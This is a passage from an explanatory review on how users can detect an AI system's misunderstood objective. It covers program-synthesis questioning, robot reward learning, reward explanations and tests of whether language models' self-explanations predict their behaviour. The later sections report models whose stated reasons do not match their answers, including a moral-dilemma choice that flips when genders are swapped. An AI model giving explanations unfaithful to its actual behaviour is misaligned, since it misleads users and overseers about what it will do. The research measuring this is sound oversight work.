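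For tables, it would often be easy to show an actual example instead of describing one. One of the paper's questions describes a table with two rows and two columns, with −1 and 0 in the first column, and asks about the output. A program could fill in the other two cells and display the table. Examples are harder to construct for nested data files and photos. Earlier tools could construct an input to fit a logical condition when the data were numbers or short strings, but Barnaby and colleagues consider this an open problem for richer data. The clearest advantage of words in their results is that a sentence can describe a photo that isn't in Alice's collection and that nobody knows how to produce reliably.

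### Real answers from 18 students

Barnaby and colleagues also had 18 computer science students answer both kinds of question. Each student worked on three of the four task types, once with Socrates and once with an older method (SampleSy for tables and data files, SmartLabel for photos).

| Kind of task | Correct, choosing an option | Correct, producing the output | Seconds, choosing | Seconds, producing |
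|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restructuring tables | 93.8% | 86.7% | 60.5 | 98.8 |
| Restructuring nested data files | 77.8% | 54.1% | 59.9 | 70.5 |
| Editing photos | 88.2% | 57.9% | 45.5 | 38.6 |
| Searching photos | 92.3% | 57.8% | 25.6 | 21.2 |
| All tasks | 88.5% | 64.1% | 48.2 | 55.9 |

The overall difference in accuracy is highly significant (p < 0.001). The difference in time is significant only for tables.

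Guessing explains little of the gap. A guess among four options is right a quarter of the time, while a guess at a whole table is almost always wrong. But if students guessed only when they didn't know the answer, they would have needed to know about 85% of the answers to score 88.5%, and 85% is still far above 64.1%.

These figures are for single answers, and one wrong answer permanently discards the intended program. If mistakes are independent and people need as many questions as the simulated user did, the chance of answering every question correctly with Socrates would be about 75% for tables, 25% for nested data files, 60% for editing photos and 73% for searching them. With the older methods, the corresponding chances would be about 48%, 20%, 13% and 8%. Socrates loses most of its lead on data files because it asks 5.6 questions there, compared with 2.6 for SampleSy. The perfect recovery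 score is therefore weak evidence of how often these students would have ended up with the right program.

The students' mistakes help explain only one side of the gap. Barnaby and colleagues point out that a wrong output can reveal the reasoning behind it, but a wrong choice from a list does not. One student summarising messages counted two for an address when there were three, and may have understood the rule perfectly but miscounted. In a photo search, the software had failed to tag two bicycles, and a third was small, out of focus and partly hidden. One student selected nothing, and another selected the wrong objects.

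A mistake with a data file was different because a user with her own data could reasonably prefer the student's answer. The task was to build a list matching each object's name to its ID number, and one object had no ID. The reference program kept the object with an empty value, but the student left it out. The excerpt of the task description in the paper doesn't make clear which is right. Barnaby and colleagues count the student's answer as an error because they had fixed the goal in advance.

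### Why the comparison doesn't isolate words

The two conditions differed in more than the medium and the form of reply. Socrates described a class of inputs, while the older methods showed a single input. Socrates also preferred simple situations, whereas the older methods could choose a crowded photo if the answer would eliminate more programs.

The gap was smallest, at 7 points, for typing out a table, even though that is the most laborious reply. It was largest, at about 35 points, for searching photos, where students only had to select objects. Much of the difficulty in the photo tasks was probably in finding the relevant objects, and a written description had already identified those for the students. That would be an advantage of text, but it has little to do with whether people understand a rule better when they read it.

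Other studies suggest that choosing an outcome helps even when the person sees an actual case. The 15 developers who tested TiCoder, for example, judged code correctly more often when they approved or rejected a proposed output than when they had to supply it. In *Non-Programmers Can Label Programs Indirectly via Active Examples*, Zhong, Snell and colleagues used a similar approach for database queries. Their tool, APEL, looks for a small, simple database on which the candidate queries return different results, then asks a person who can't program to pick the right result. The queries selected this way were correct 75% of the time, the same as the original labels by database experts, while the language model's first choice was correct 59% of the time. The study shows that multiple choice doesn't require a verbal description of the case, but it doesn't show which works better, because Zhong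 and colleagues didn't compare their approach with written questions.

An experiment could separate these effects by using the same situations and the same goals throughout. The researchers would take situations that Socrates had chosen and find a real photo to fit each one. They could then make three comparisons:

- **Form of reply:** everyone sees the photo, but some people choose from four outcomes and others mark the faces themselves.
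- **Medium:** everyone chooses from the same four outcomes, but some people see the photo and others read a full description of it.
- **Content:** everyone reads and chooses, but some people get the full description of one photo and others get Socrates' shorter description, which fits many photos.

If the form of reply accounts for half of the 24-point gap, the researchers would need about 220 answers per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting that effect, and more if some people are consistently better than others. The experiment is feasible, since Barnaby and colleagues probably collected almost that many, about 200 per method (54 tasks with around four questions each). The experiment should also record whether each series of questions ends with the right program, and include some trials where the right program isn't on the list.

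The English wording needs a separate test, because Socrates doesn't verify GPT-4o's translation of the logical question. Barnaby and colleagues call the risk of mistranslation negligible in practice, since the translator works from simple logic with a small vocabulary. But if a translation swapped two options, a user who answered correctly would eliminate the program she wanted. The simulated user's perfect results can't rule this out, because the researchers stipulated that its answers were correct. A test for swaps could give a second language model the English question and one candidate program's behaviour, then check whether the model picks the option Socrates computed for that program. Repeating this for every candidate would catch a swap before the user saw the question.

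### Teaching with examples, words or both

Socrates puts the situation and the outcomes into words. Another way to combine words and examples is to state a rule and illustrate it. Moskvichev and co-authors tested this with human teachers in *Teaching categories via examples and explanations* (2023). According to *Sharing visual teaching categories through language* (2023), a summary from the Santa Fe Institute, words and examples worked equally well when teachers could provide as much material as they liked, and using both worked best.

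The teachers first learned to sort drawings of fish into two types, by features such as the width of the mouth opening or the height of the tail. They then prepared three lessons. One contained only a written message, one contained only example fish they made with sliders, and one could contain both. Each student received one lesson and sorted 30 new fish.

In the first experiment, with 99 teachers and 171 students, the median student sorted 97% of the fish correctly when taught with both examples and words, 97% with examples alone and 90% with words alone. Using both was significantly better than words alone (p = 0.04) but not significantly better than examples alone (p = 0.09). In the second experiment, with 113 teachers and 316 students, using both was significantly better than using either alone. The odds of a correct answer with both were about 1.6 times the odds with words alone and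 1.7 times the odds with examples alone.

However, the combined lessons were also about twice as long as the others, counting eight words as one example. Moskvichev and co-authors doubt that length explains the benefit, because longer lessons of the same kind didn't produce better results, and teachers could have lengthened any lesson if they had thought it would help. These arguments are reasonable, but they don't replace a comparison between lessons of equal length.

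The third experiment fixed the length of a lesson at ten words or two examples, but it left out lessons that combined the two. Allowing both would have meant explaining to teachers how many words counted as one example. So the only experiment that controlled the amount of material can't show whether combining words and examples helps.

With these limits, students' scores fell into two clusters, one near chance and one much higher, as if a lesson had either worked or failed. The researchers estimated how the chance of success changed when the fish varied in four features instead of two. The 95% interval ran from a drop of 61 percentage points to a rise of 1 for examples, and from a drop of 40 points to a rise of 21 for words. The Santa Fe Institute's summary describes talking as more reliable when material was limited. The estimates support this only weakly, because the intervals overlap so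 much. However, the limits restricted words more than examples, since two examples were typical of a lesson in the earlier experiments and ten words were unusually few.

*A picture is worth 717 words*, an earlier paper on the same question, proposes that words give the rough form of a category and examples refine it. The scheduling assistant could write "I'm not sure what counts as early for you" to identify the feature, and show a 9:30 invitation to help fix the boundary. The third experiment only partly supported this idea. When the two types of fish looked more alike, students who had understood the lesson became less accurate in both conditions, and examples did not clearly reduce the drop.

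The teachers' messages also make the comparison less clear. In the first two experiments, more than 70% of the messages described typical members of a type, as in "Type A fish have no tail," so many of these "verbal" lessons included examples in words. The teachers also knew the right rule, as in the teaching games that Sumers and colleagues ran.

### Replaying a learned behaviour with spoken reasons

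In *Interactive Program Generation for Modeling Collaborative Physical Activities from Narrated Demonstrations* (Kim, He and colleagues, 2025), the user and the system each combine demonstration with speech. A user wearing a mixed-reality headset acts out a soccer tactic with virtual players and explains it aloud. A language model turns the recording into a program. The system then runs the program with a virtual player, pausing before each action to speak a reason for it. The user can stop the replay, point to a place on the field and say what should change.

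In the paper's example, the user teaches a player to draw a defender away from the goal. A silent replay might show the player running to the left, which fits "go left", "go to either side" and "get away from the defender". The system removes some of this ambiguity by explaining aloud that a run to either side will draw the defender out and open up a pass. The replay shows details the explanation leaves out, such as how far to run. In one sample correction, the user stops the replay and marks a spot further out.

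Kim and colleagues tested the system with 20 people who had played soccer competitively but didn't program. Each taught the system one of three tactics with two narrated demonstrations. They could correct the program once after seeing it as a flow chart and again after watching the replays. They scored it before and after these corrections on a list of requirements, such as passing to a teammate and scoring a goal. The corrections significantly improved the programs.

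This is evidence that people can use the combination to find and fix mistakes, but not that it works better than either part alone. No group got only the replays or only the reasons, and everyone also saw the flow chart. The participants had read the scoring list before they started teaching, so they knew what to look for. Kim and colleagues also asked them to keep to their original tactic even if they thought of a better one. This made progress easier to measure, but it meant the study didn't cover users who change their minds.

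The spoken reasons also need checking. The language model writes each one as free text next to the code for the action, so the system speaks it at the right moment even if it misstates the condition that triggers the action. For example, a player might say that the path to a teammate is clear when the program has checked only the distance to the teammate. The user would notice the error only if a replay happened to put a defender in the way.

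The system also presents just one program at a time. To surface competing objectives, it would have to find a scene in which two programs act differently and replay the scene with each. For example, when the teammate and the goal are both open, one program might pass and the other shoot. The narration could then describe the choice: "I can't tell whether you want me to pass first or shoot first."

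## Which channel shows people that an objective was misunderstood?

A system that asks "Should I pass first or shoot first?" has already found where its candidate objectives differ, so the person only has to compare two rules. Often, though, a learner has settled on a single objective that is partly wrong, and the person has to search for the error with no hint about where it is.

Behaviour can expose any kind of mistake, including one about a feature the learner has never considered. But a robot arm's movement has a speed, a height, a tilt and a distance from every object in the room, so a viewer may blame the wrong feature. If the learner names the right feature in a sentence, the viewer doesn't have to search for it.

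### How a robot finds what its teacher neglected

A robot has to find a neglected feature before it can name it. To do this, Merker and colleagues look at how much each feature varies across the demonstrations. When a teacher concentrates on keeping the coffee cup upright, the cup's tilt hardly changes between demonstrations, while its distance from the neglected laptop varies widely.

How much variation counts as a lot depends on the feature. The researchers therefore simulate many demonstrators, some who care about a feature and some who ignore it, and record the typical variance for each group. The robot then compares every possible set U of neglected features:

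P(U | σ²) ∝ P(U) × Πᵢ P(σᵢ² | oᵢ).

Here σᵢ² is the variance of feature i across the real demonstrations, and oᵢ is 0 if feature i is in U and 1 otherwise. The robot picks the set with the highest probability.

Suppose there are two features and all four sets are equally likely beforehand. The observed variance in laptop distance has a likelihood of 0.6 if the teacher neglected the laptop and 0.1 if she attended to it. For the cup's tilt, the likelihoods are 0.1 and 0.7.

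| Neglected features | Likelihood | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 | 12.5% |
| Laptop distance | 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 | 75.0% |
| Tilt | 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 | 1.8% |
| Both | 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 | 10.7% |

High variance can mean either that the person neglected a feature or that they are indifferent to it. To avoid pointless questions, a language model (GPT-5.2) first removes features that a typical person wouldn't care about, such as the distance to an apple. The robot then asks about the remaining features, saying, for example, "I am uncertain how to handle distance to the laptop."

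In simulation, asking about the features chosen this way generally recovered the true reward faster than asking about random ones. But the robot doesn't always get a neglected feature wrong. When the simulated teacher neglected the cup's height above the table, the learned reward was good from the start, because paths that did well on the other features also tended to do well on height.

The method can also miss features the assistant should ask about. Merker and colleagues note that a feature may go untaught because nothing in the training set-up made it vary, yet their test would count its low variance as a sign of care. For example, start time, length and guests didn't vary across the scheduling assistant's three refused meetings, so the test would prompt no questions, although the assistant can't tell which of them mattered. The assistant would have to compare its candidate rules instead.

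### Naming the feature or acting out the mistake

Merker and colleagues then had 12 people teach a real robot arm to carry a mug to the edge of a table. Everyone heard the four goals in advance: keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, stay away from electronics, and stay away from people. Earlier demonstrations had taught the robot but neglected one of these goals, and each participant gave three more demonstrations by guiding the arm by hand. The neglected goal was staying away from a person in one task and from a laptop in the other.

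Each participant did both tasks under all three conditions: no guidance, watching the robot act out what it had learned, and hearing it name the feature. The researchers added the new demonstrations to the old ones, learned a reward from the combined set, and measured how good the resulting behaviour was by the true reward. On a scale where 1 is the full range of rewards in the test set, the average changes were:

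| What the robot did before asking | Change in reward |
|---|---|
| Named the feature | +0.021 |
| Acted out what it had learned | −0.016 |
| Gave no guidance | −0.018 |

Naming the feature worked significantly better than either alternative (p < 0.001), and watching the robot worked no better than having no guidance. Participants' accounts suggest why. After watching a movement, they often misidentified the feature that the robot had failed to learn, whereas nearly all said they had emphasised the feature after hearing it named.

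This is the most direct evidence that people can watch a robot act on a wrong objective and miss what is wrong with it. Participants had good reason to look for a fault, since the experimenters had told them the robot was bad at the task, and they had only four goals to check. But they saw just one movement, with nothing to compare it to. If the robot had shown two paths, one near the laptop and one far from it, the difference would have been much easier to spot.

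The reward scores are weaker evidence for naming than they appear, because the robot learned differently when it had named a feature. It treated the new demonstrations as being about that feature, giving them more weight for it and less for the others. It couldn't do this when people had chosen for themselves what to correct. Without this weighting, demonstrations given after an explanation changed the reward by −0.017, about the same as in the other two conditions. When the researchers applied the weighting to all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant (p ≥ 0.183), though the trend still favoured naming.

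Most of the measured gain therefore came from the robot knowing what its teacher was trying to show. This is an advantage of telling, but the robot might be able to learn the same thing in other ways. For example, it could act out its mistake and then ask, "What were you correcting?", though no condition tested this.

The explanations were also always correct, because the experimenters supplied the right feature instead of relying on the variance test. A robot that named the wrong feature would have drawn participants' attention away from the real problem. Participants had been told to focus on the named feature, and when the robot named distance to a person, they became less consistent about everything else. The spread in their distance from the laptop, for instance, was 3.4 times as large as without guidance.

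Participants could misunderstand even a correct name. Some took "uncertain about distance to the laptop" as a request to show a safe working distance, and moved closer than they had in the other conditions. Others kept as far away as they could, so average distances hardly changed while the spread between participants grew.

Participants didn't clearly prefer the explanation, either. Five preferred it, five preferred watching the robot, and two preferred no guidance. One participant who liked watching said it allowed the "smallest perturbation to an existing trajectory", while another liked the explanation because it narrowed the task to one thing. Reported workload didn't differ significantly.

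### Two paths and a sentence

Merker and colleagues suggest pairing the feature's name with a picture of the behaviour. Their follow-up, *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), does something similar. The robot shows two paths that differ on the neglected feature, says which feature it is unsure about, and asks which path is better. The person can see both paths, so she no longer has to guess whether "distance" means a safe minimum or as far as possible.

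The robot uses its diagnosis both to choose a pair of paths and to interpret the person's choice between them. It keeps what it learned about the features the teacher handled well, assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero, and treats the neglected features as completely unknown. The usual search for the most informative pair then selects paths that differ on the neglected features. The robot assumes that the person will judge only the features it named, so it applies the usual model of noisy choices to those features alone.

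In simulation, the improved starting point beat the standard method by up to 30.8% when the robot could ask only a few questions. In a user study, the starting point and the spoken explanation each significantly improved the learned reward, and each made the other more useful. This result is better evidence for combining channels than the first study's, because no condition in that study included both a movement and a named feature.

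Counting only the named features can mislead the robot when its diagnosis is wrong. Suppose the robot asks the person to compare distances from a bystander, and she chooses path A because path B would spill the coffee. The robot takes her answer as a fact about the bystander. It would make the same error if she rejected path B because it crosses an open notebook, which the robot has no feature for. This couldn't happen with the simulated users, because their answers depended only on the named features. A third button for "something else is wrong" would let real users report such objections.

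### Explaining features or explaining behaviour

A robot can also explain its whole objective and let the person look for mistakes. Sanneman and Shah (2021), in *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, divide such explanations into those about features and those about behaviour. Applied to a scheduling assistant that scores meetings, their six types might look like this:

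| Type | Based on | What the user would get |
|---|---|---|
| Full reward | Features | Early −5, long −2, external −1 |
| Subset | Features | Early −5, the largest weight |
| Abstraction | Features | "Draining" meetings −6, with several features combined |
| Demonstrations | Behaviour | The best and worst possible week by the assistant's score |
| Summary | Behaviour | The decisions where a wrong choice would cost most |
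| Decomposition | Behaviour | One decision, with each feature's contribution to it |

The division is one of content, not medium, since a bar chart can show weights without a sentence.

Sanneman and Shah also propose four measures of understanding. In two of them, the person describes how the robot decides, either freely or by choosing from a list of features. The score is the overlap between her account (H) and the truth (R), |H ∩ R| / |H ∪ R|, where each set contains the relevant features and their order of importance. If the assistant considers start time and length, in that order, and the user says start time and guests, in that order, the sets share one item out of five and she scores 0.2. The other two measures test behaviour. In one, she chooses between trajectories as the robot would. In the other, she produces the best trajectory she can, and her score is the share of the maximum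 reward it earns.

The same user might do well on the behavioural tests if most of the test meetings the assistant would decline happen to be early. Sanneman (2023) found this distinction in human data in *Transparent Value Alignment*, where a statistical analysis of the measures identified two components: how well a person's features and weights match the agent's, and how well their behaviour matches. A user can therefore predict what a system will do next and still be wrong about why, which leaves her unprepared when circumstances change.

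Sanneman and Shah expected explanations of features to work better for simple objectives and explanations of behaviour to work better for complex ones. *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) reports their later experiments, which varied the number of features in the reward. With more features, participants had a higher workload and understood the reward less well, but giving them the reward directly was effective at every level of complexity. Complete or nearly complete information raised workload. Abstractions were the next most effective and were associated with lower workload when the reward was complex.

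The result favours verbal descriptions, but like the teaching games, these experiments tested whether people understood an objective, not whether they noticed that it conflicted with their own wishes. A user may understand "Early −5, long −2, external −1" and still not be reminded that she keeps Fridays free.

Abstractions can hide mistakes too. Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, generate them automatically by choosing a grouping Z that maximises

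I(Y; Z) − λ I(X; Z).

The first term measures how much information the grouping gives about the reward Y, the second measures how much detail it keeps about the features X, and λ sets how heavily that detail is penalized. In two test domains, more detailed explanations were associated with higher workload, and groupings that predicted the reward badly were associated with poorer understanding of the features.

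A heavy penalty on detail merges situations that the agent values about equally, but the misunderstanding may be that the user values them very differently. For example, if a robot treats passing close to a person and passing close to a laptop as equally bad, an abstraction may combine them as "obstacles". A user who would have objected to "I treat you and the laptop alike" will see no problem with "I keep away from obstacles".

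### When people watch and still misjudge the goal

In *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification*, Towers, Du and colleagues (2025) found that people identified an agent's goal more accurately from video explanations than from text. They trained agents to play Ms. Pac-Man with four goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, or losing a life as fast as possible. One hundred people saw explanations of the agents' decisions and chose the goal from these four options, so guessing would be right 25% of the time.

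| Explanation | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Video of the agent in a similar situation during training | 53.0% |
| Text and a chart of the rewards it expects over the next 40 steps | 34.9% |
| Sentence describing its next action | 28.7% |
| Image highlighting what most influenced its next action | 22.5% |

The sentences described an action or a sequence of rewards, and none named the goal. An explanation such as "I earn a point for every dot" would have revealed it. The study is therefore consistent with the finding that direct reward information works. It also shows that words help little when they describe something other than the objective, and that a few seconds of behaviour can then help more.

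Video often failed to show people that the agent was trying to lose a life. Only 45 of 100 answers based on video were right, and 21 said the agent was trying to survive. The chart and text did slightly better for this goal, at 50.5%, because only this goal gave negative rewards. These participants chose from four options that included the correct goal, whereas a user who assumes that her system is trying to do what she asked has no such prompt.

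Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. People who said they were very confident after reading about the next action were right 20.8% of the time, which is below chance. Ratings of how easy each explanation was to use didn't correlate with accuracy either. So if a user says she understands her assistant's rule, that is weak evidence that she would have noticed a mistake in it.

### Right behaviour for the wrong reason

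Watching can't reveal a mistake if the behaviour is correct every time the person looks. *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) describes a self-driving car that learned from drivers who stopped for people walking dogs but never met a dog alone. The car should stop for pedestrians or dogs, but it may have learned to ignore dogs, to stop only for pedestrians with dogs, or to stop for anything, including leaves. It would stop for a person with two dogs under any of these rules.

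Their method, REVEALE, asks the car to explain its reward in that familiar situation:

1. A tester picks a situation from the training data.
2. The learner gives the reward it assigns there and how much each feature contributed.
3. The tester approves or rejects the explanation.
4. After a rejection, the learner explains a different candidate reward, and the tester says which explanation is closer to the right reasoning.
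5. The learner drops candidates that conflict with the feedback, and the process repeats.

If the dogs contribute almost nothing to the car's explanation, the tester can infer that the car may not stop for a dog alone, without staging that situation or finding it in the data. For rewards that are weighted sums of features, Mahmud and colleagues show that ranking one random pair of explanations halves the space of candidate rewards on average, so about seven rankings would remove 99% of it. They acknowledge that real pairs may not be random as the proof assumes.

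In simulated tests, the learned rewards improved greatly, while adding more ranked trajectories of the old kind stopped helping. The form of the explanation mattered a great deal, as these average rewards in the test environments show:

| | Dog-walking task | Avoiding lava |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | −2.00 | −2.50 |
| No explanations | −4.19 | −7.72 |
| Contributions with plus and minus signs | −2.01 | −2.50 |
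| Contributions without signs | −15.6 | −5.50 |

An explanation without plus or minus signs shows that dogs matter, but not whether the car is rewarded for stopping for them or for driving on. In the dog-walking task, learning from such explanations was much worse than learning without any.

Mahmud and colleagues report no test with human participants, and their analysis assumes that all feedback is correct. But a person who reads that a car stopped almost entirely because of the pedestrian may find that reasonable. To reject the explanation, she has to imagine the dog without its owner. Showing her a simulated dog alone on the road would require less imagination, but a person or program would first have to think of that case.

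### When the real rule is not on the list

All of these explanations describe features that the learner already has. Merker and colleagues assume that the robot starts with a suitable list of features, and REVEALE can report a low weight for dogs only because "dogs" is one of its inputs. Misunderstandings are hardest to surface when they involve a feature the learner lacks.

Suppose the scheduling assistant's user declines any meeting that doesn't leave her a free half-hour beforehand to prepare. The three meetings she declined all started at 9, when her working day begins. The assistant's list of hypotheses contains only "decline early", "decline long" and "decline external". The table shows what the assistant would learn if she always answered truthfully.

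| What the assistant presents | Her likely reply | What the assistant concludes |
|---|---|---|
| A short internal invitation for 9 a.m. | Decline | "Decline early" is right |
| A refused meeting moved to 3 p.m. on a free afternoon | Accept | "Decline early" is right |
| "Is it the early start, the length or the guests?" | "The early start", as the closest option | "Decline early" is right |
| "I decline meetings before 10. I look only at start time, length and guests." | Perhaps "You should check whether I have time to prepare" | A feature is missing |
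| A short internal invitation for 2 p.m., straight after another meeting | Decline | None of the three rules fits |

The first three exchanges leave the assistant certain of a wrong rule. The counterfactual fails because moving the meeting to 3 p.m. also gives her time to prepare, which is the missing feature. Pairs of trajectories chosen to explain a learned reward would have the same weakness if the two paths differed in something the robot doesn't track.

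The fourth exchange works because the assistant tells her what it ignores. No single case can show her that, and the assistant can say it reliably because it has a list of its own inputs. But she still has to think of what is missing, and "I decline meetings before 10" matches her recent behaviour well enough that she might just agree.

In the fifth exchange, she declines an invitation because she can't prepare for it, and she doesn't need to notice anything about the rule to do so. A search for distinguishing cases would never choose this invitation, because all three rules accept it. A learner that asks only about cases where its candidate rules disagree never tests the beliefs they share, which is where a missing objective shows up.

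The remedy is to ask some questions about cases where all the candidates agree. If the assistant's remaining rule is wrong about 20% of meetings, five random checks have a 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67% chance of including one of those meetings, and ten have an 89% chance. Each invitation must appear with the rest of her day, as it would in her calendar. If the assistant shows only its start time, length and guests, she can't see that she has no time to prepare.

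One surprising reply could be a slip, so the learner needs a way to decide when its whole list is at fault. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, have a robot estimate how well its best hypothesis explains what people do. In their example, someone keeps pushing the arm down to hold a cup closer to the table, but the robot has no feature for height above the table. It estimates a confidence β along with the objective θ, using

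P(u | θ, β) ∝ exp(−β C_θ(u)),

where u is the person's input and C_θ(u) is its cost under objective θ. If the input looks costly under every objective, only a low β can explain it, and the robot infers that it may lack the right objective altogether.

For yes/no replies, a simple version assumes that a reply matches the right rule with probability 1 / (1 + e^−β). If the best rule matches five of six replies, the estimate of β is ln 5 ≈ 1.6. If it matches only three, the estimate is 0, and the rule predicts her answers no better than a coin toss.

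In *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018), the robot learns less from corrections it can't explain. This prevents it from drawing a wrong lesson but doesn't add the missing feature. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020), the robot stops updating the old objective once its confidence falls below a threshold, and starts learning a new feature.

Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong hypothesis can sometimes explain a person's input fairly well, so the robot treats the mismatch as noise. This happens more often with a richer list of hypotheses, and only more varied input will expose the error. The robot can also mistake careless answers for a sign that the user's rule is missing from the list, because both produce the same low confidence.

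When the cases show that the assistant is missing something, a verbal question can help identify it. After a few replies that fit none of its rules, the assistant could show her the 2 p.m. invitation again and write: "I expected you to accept this, and start time, length and guests don't explain why you didn't. What am I missing?" The question directs her to a specific surprise and leaves the answer open. If she replies that she had no time to prepare, the assistant could check what she means by "time to prepare" by showing her an invitation with only 15 free minutes before it.

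## Do verbal descriptions match what the model does?

The scheduling assistant could truthfully report that it looks only at start time, length and guests, because its program contains that list. A language model that manages a calendar reads the whole inbox and has no such list. The same network produces both its decision and its explanation, but nothing forces the two to agree. For example, the model may write "I declined because it was early" and then accept the next 9 a.m. invitation.

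To critics, the decisive objection to verbal descriptions is that they help only if the learner behaves as described, whereas a program can run a case and record what the learner does with it. Defenders answer that researchers can test descriptions too, by asking someone to predict from them what the learner will do next.

### Predicting the next answer from an explanation

*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) presents such a test. It measures counterfactual simulatability, which is how well someone who has read a model's explanation can predict the model's output on changed inputs. If a model answers that eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly, a reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly. That prediction is correct if the model gives that answer, even though penguins can't fly.

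In one of their examples, GPT-4 answered that it is hard to get a bacon sandwich in Casablanca because most Moroccans are Muslim and seldom eat pork. It then answered that pork belly is not hard to find there. The explanation was coherent and factually sound, but it misled the reader about how GPT-4 would answer the pork belly question.

Chen and colleagues score explanations on two measures. Let C* be the set of changed inputs for which the explanation implies an answer, h(x′) the reader's prediction for input x′, and o(x′) the model's actual output. Then

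precision = (1 / |C*|) × Σ 1[h(x′) = o(x′)]

generality = 1 − average of α(x′, x″) over all pairs in C*.

The bracket 1[…] equals 1 when the prediction and output match and 0 otherwise. The similarity α can be the number of distinct words two inputs share, divided by the number of distinct words across both.

Suppose the assistant declines an early, long, external meeting and explains, "I decline early meetings." But it accepts early meetings that are short and internal.

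| Changed meeting | Reader's prediction | What the assistant does |
|---|---|---|
| Early, short, internal | Decline | Accepts |
| Early, long, internal | Decline | Declines |
| Early, short, external | Decline | Declines |
| Late, long, external | None, since the sentence covers only early meetings | Accepts |

The last meeting doesn't count, and two of the three remaining predictions are right, so precision is 2/3. The first and second meetings have four distinct words between them and share two, so their similarity is 0.5. The first and third also have a similarity of 0.5, while the second and third share one of five words, for a similarity of 0.2. The average similarity is 0.4, so generality is 1 − 0.4 = 0.6.

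If explanations were scored on precision alone, one that merely repeats the case would score well. For example, "I decline meetings that are early, long and external" is correct about every meeting it covers, but it covers almost none beyond the original case.

In 2023, Chen and colleagues had people read explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and then predict the models' answers to yes/no questions that require several facts. The predictions were correct 77% to 84% of the time. The researchers also had the models choose which of two replies people would prefer, as a reward model does. For this task GPT-4 made the predictions instead of people, and 85% to 93% were correct. When the researchers made models defend the answer they had not chosen, the share of correct predictions on the yes/no questions fell from 83% to 38%, which shows that this measure can detect bad explanations.

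Those models are old, but one result still matters. People's ratings of an explanation's plausibility had almost no correlation with its precision (0.01 to 0.02), so a user who finds the assistant's reason convincing has learned very little about whether the assistant acts on it.

### Explanations that improved predictions

Precision gives an explanation credit for predictions the reader would have got right anyway. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, correct for this by measuring accuracy with and without the explanation:

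gain = (A_with − A_without) / (1 − A_without).

If predictors are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 78% with it, the gain is 0.08 / 0.30 = 27% of the possible improvement. A negative gain means the explanation misleads predictors.

In one study, 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, judged short profiles and explained their answers. They had to decide, for example, whether a patient has heart disease or whether an employee will soon leave. Five models, some of them also among the 18, then predicted each model's answers for other real profiles that differed from the originals in at most two features. Across 7,000 pairs of profiles, every model's explanations improved these predictions on average, raising accuracy by 4 to 11 percentage points, or 11% to 37% of the possible improvement.

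Most of that help came from having a sensible reason for the answer, rather than from any special knowledge the model had of itself. The researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. The gain fell only from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 family, and by even less for the other families.

The averages also hide some bad failures. Depending on the model, between 6% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, a car would kill four men if it drove straight on and four women if it swerved. GPT-5.2 chose to drive straight on, citing the principle that it should not actively intervene. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Explanations achieved 43% of the possible improvement on diabetes cases but only 6% on moral dilemmas, the task that comes closest to testing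 a model's values.

These predictors were all models, but Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, also tested 28 people. The participants saw GPT-4's answer to a yes/no question and predicted its answer to a follow-up, first without its explanation and then with it. Their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or 14 more correct predictions out of 700, which could be chance. Their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some of the rise in confidence may come from seeing the question a second time, but the result is still worrying, because explanations could make a user much surer of what her assistant will do while barely improving her predictions.

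Participants' notes suggest that an explanation helps when it states a criterion the model goes on to use. One participant read that school lunch programmes serve eligible students and applied that condition, as GPT-4 did, to a question about how many students are guaranteed lunch. Another read a comparison between mail carriers and people in more dangerous jobs, which sounded relevant but misled them about how GPT-4 would answer a question on police officers.

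Model judges gained far more from explanations than people did, about 30 percentage points for a weaker judge and 15 for a stronger one. These figures are a poor guide to how much explanations help people. The judges' yes/no predictions matched people's only about 60% of the time. The judges could also decline to guess, and the scoring seems to have counted unanswered questions as wrong, because on one type of question the weaker judge scored 40.5% without explanations, below the 50% expected from guessing. An explanation could then raise the score just by getting the judge to answer.

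### Where the words come from

An explanation of a model's output can come from the model itself or from feature attribution, in which a program changes parts of the input and records which changes affect the output most. A template can then turn the result into a sentence such as "The model mainly relies on the following sentences." *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026) compared such sentences with explanations that three small open models wrote themselves. Each model answered a question about a Wikipedia passage, and GPT-5-mini predicted its answer to a second question about the same passage.

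| Explanation | Gain in exactly correct predictions, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The model's step-by-step reasoning before it answers | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Most influential sentence, in a template | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| The model's justification after it answers | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Most influential evidence, rewritten fluently by another model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Most influential word, in a template | −1.1 to 0.6 |

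Rewriting the attributed sentences in fluent prose removed most of their value. The stiff template presented the evidence itself, which was more useful to the predictor than a smoother description of it.

Step-by-step reasoning did best, but partly because it contained information about the passage. Llama's reasoning improved predictions of Llama's own answers by 24.0 points and predictions of the other two models' answers by 18.2 points on average. In one of the paper's successful examples, the reasoning includes the fact that the passage doesn't mention the office that the second question asks about. A predictor can use that fact without learning anything about how Llama in particular decides. But a user who wants to check her assistant needs to know what it does differently from other sensible assistants.

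### Odd behaviour in real conversations

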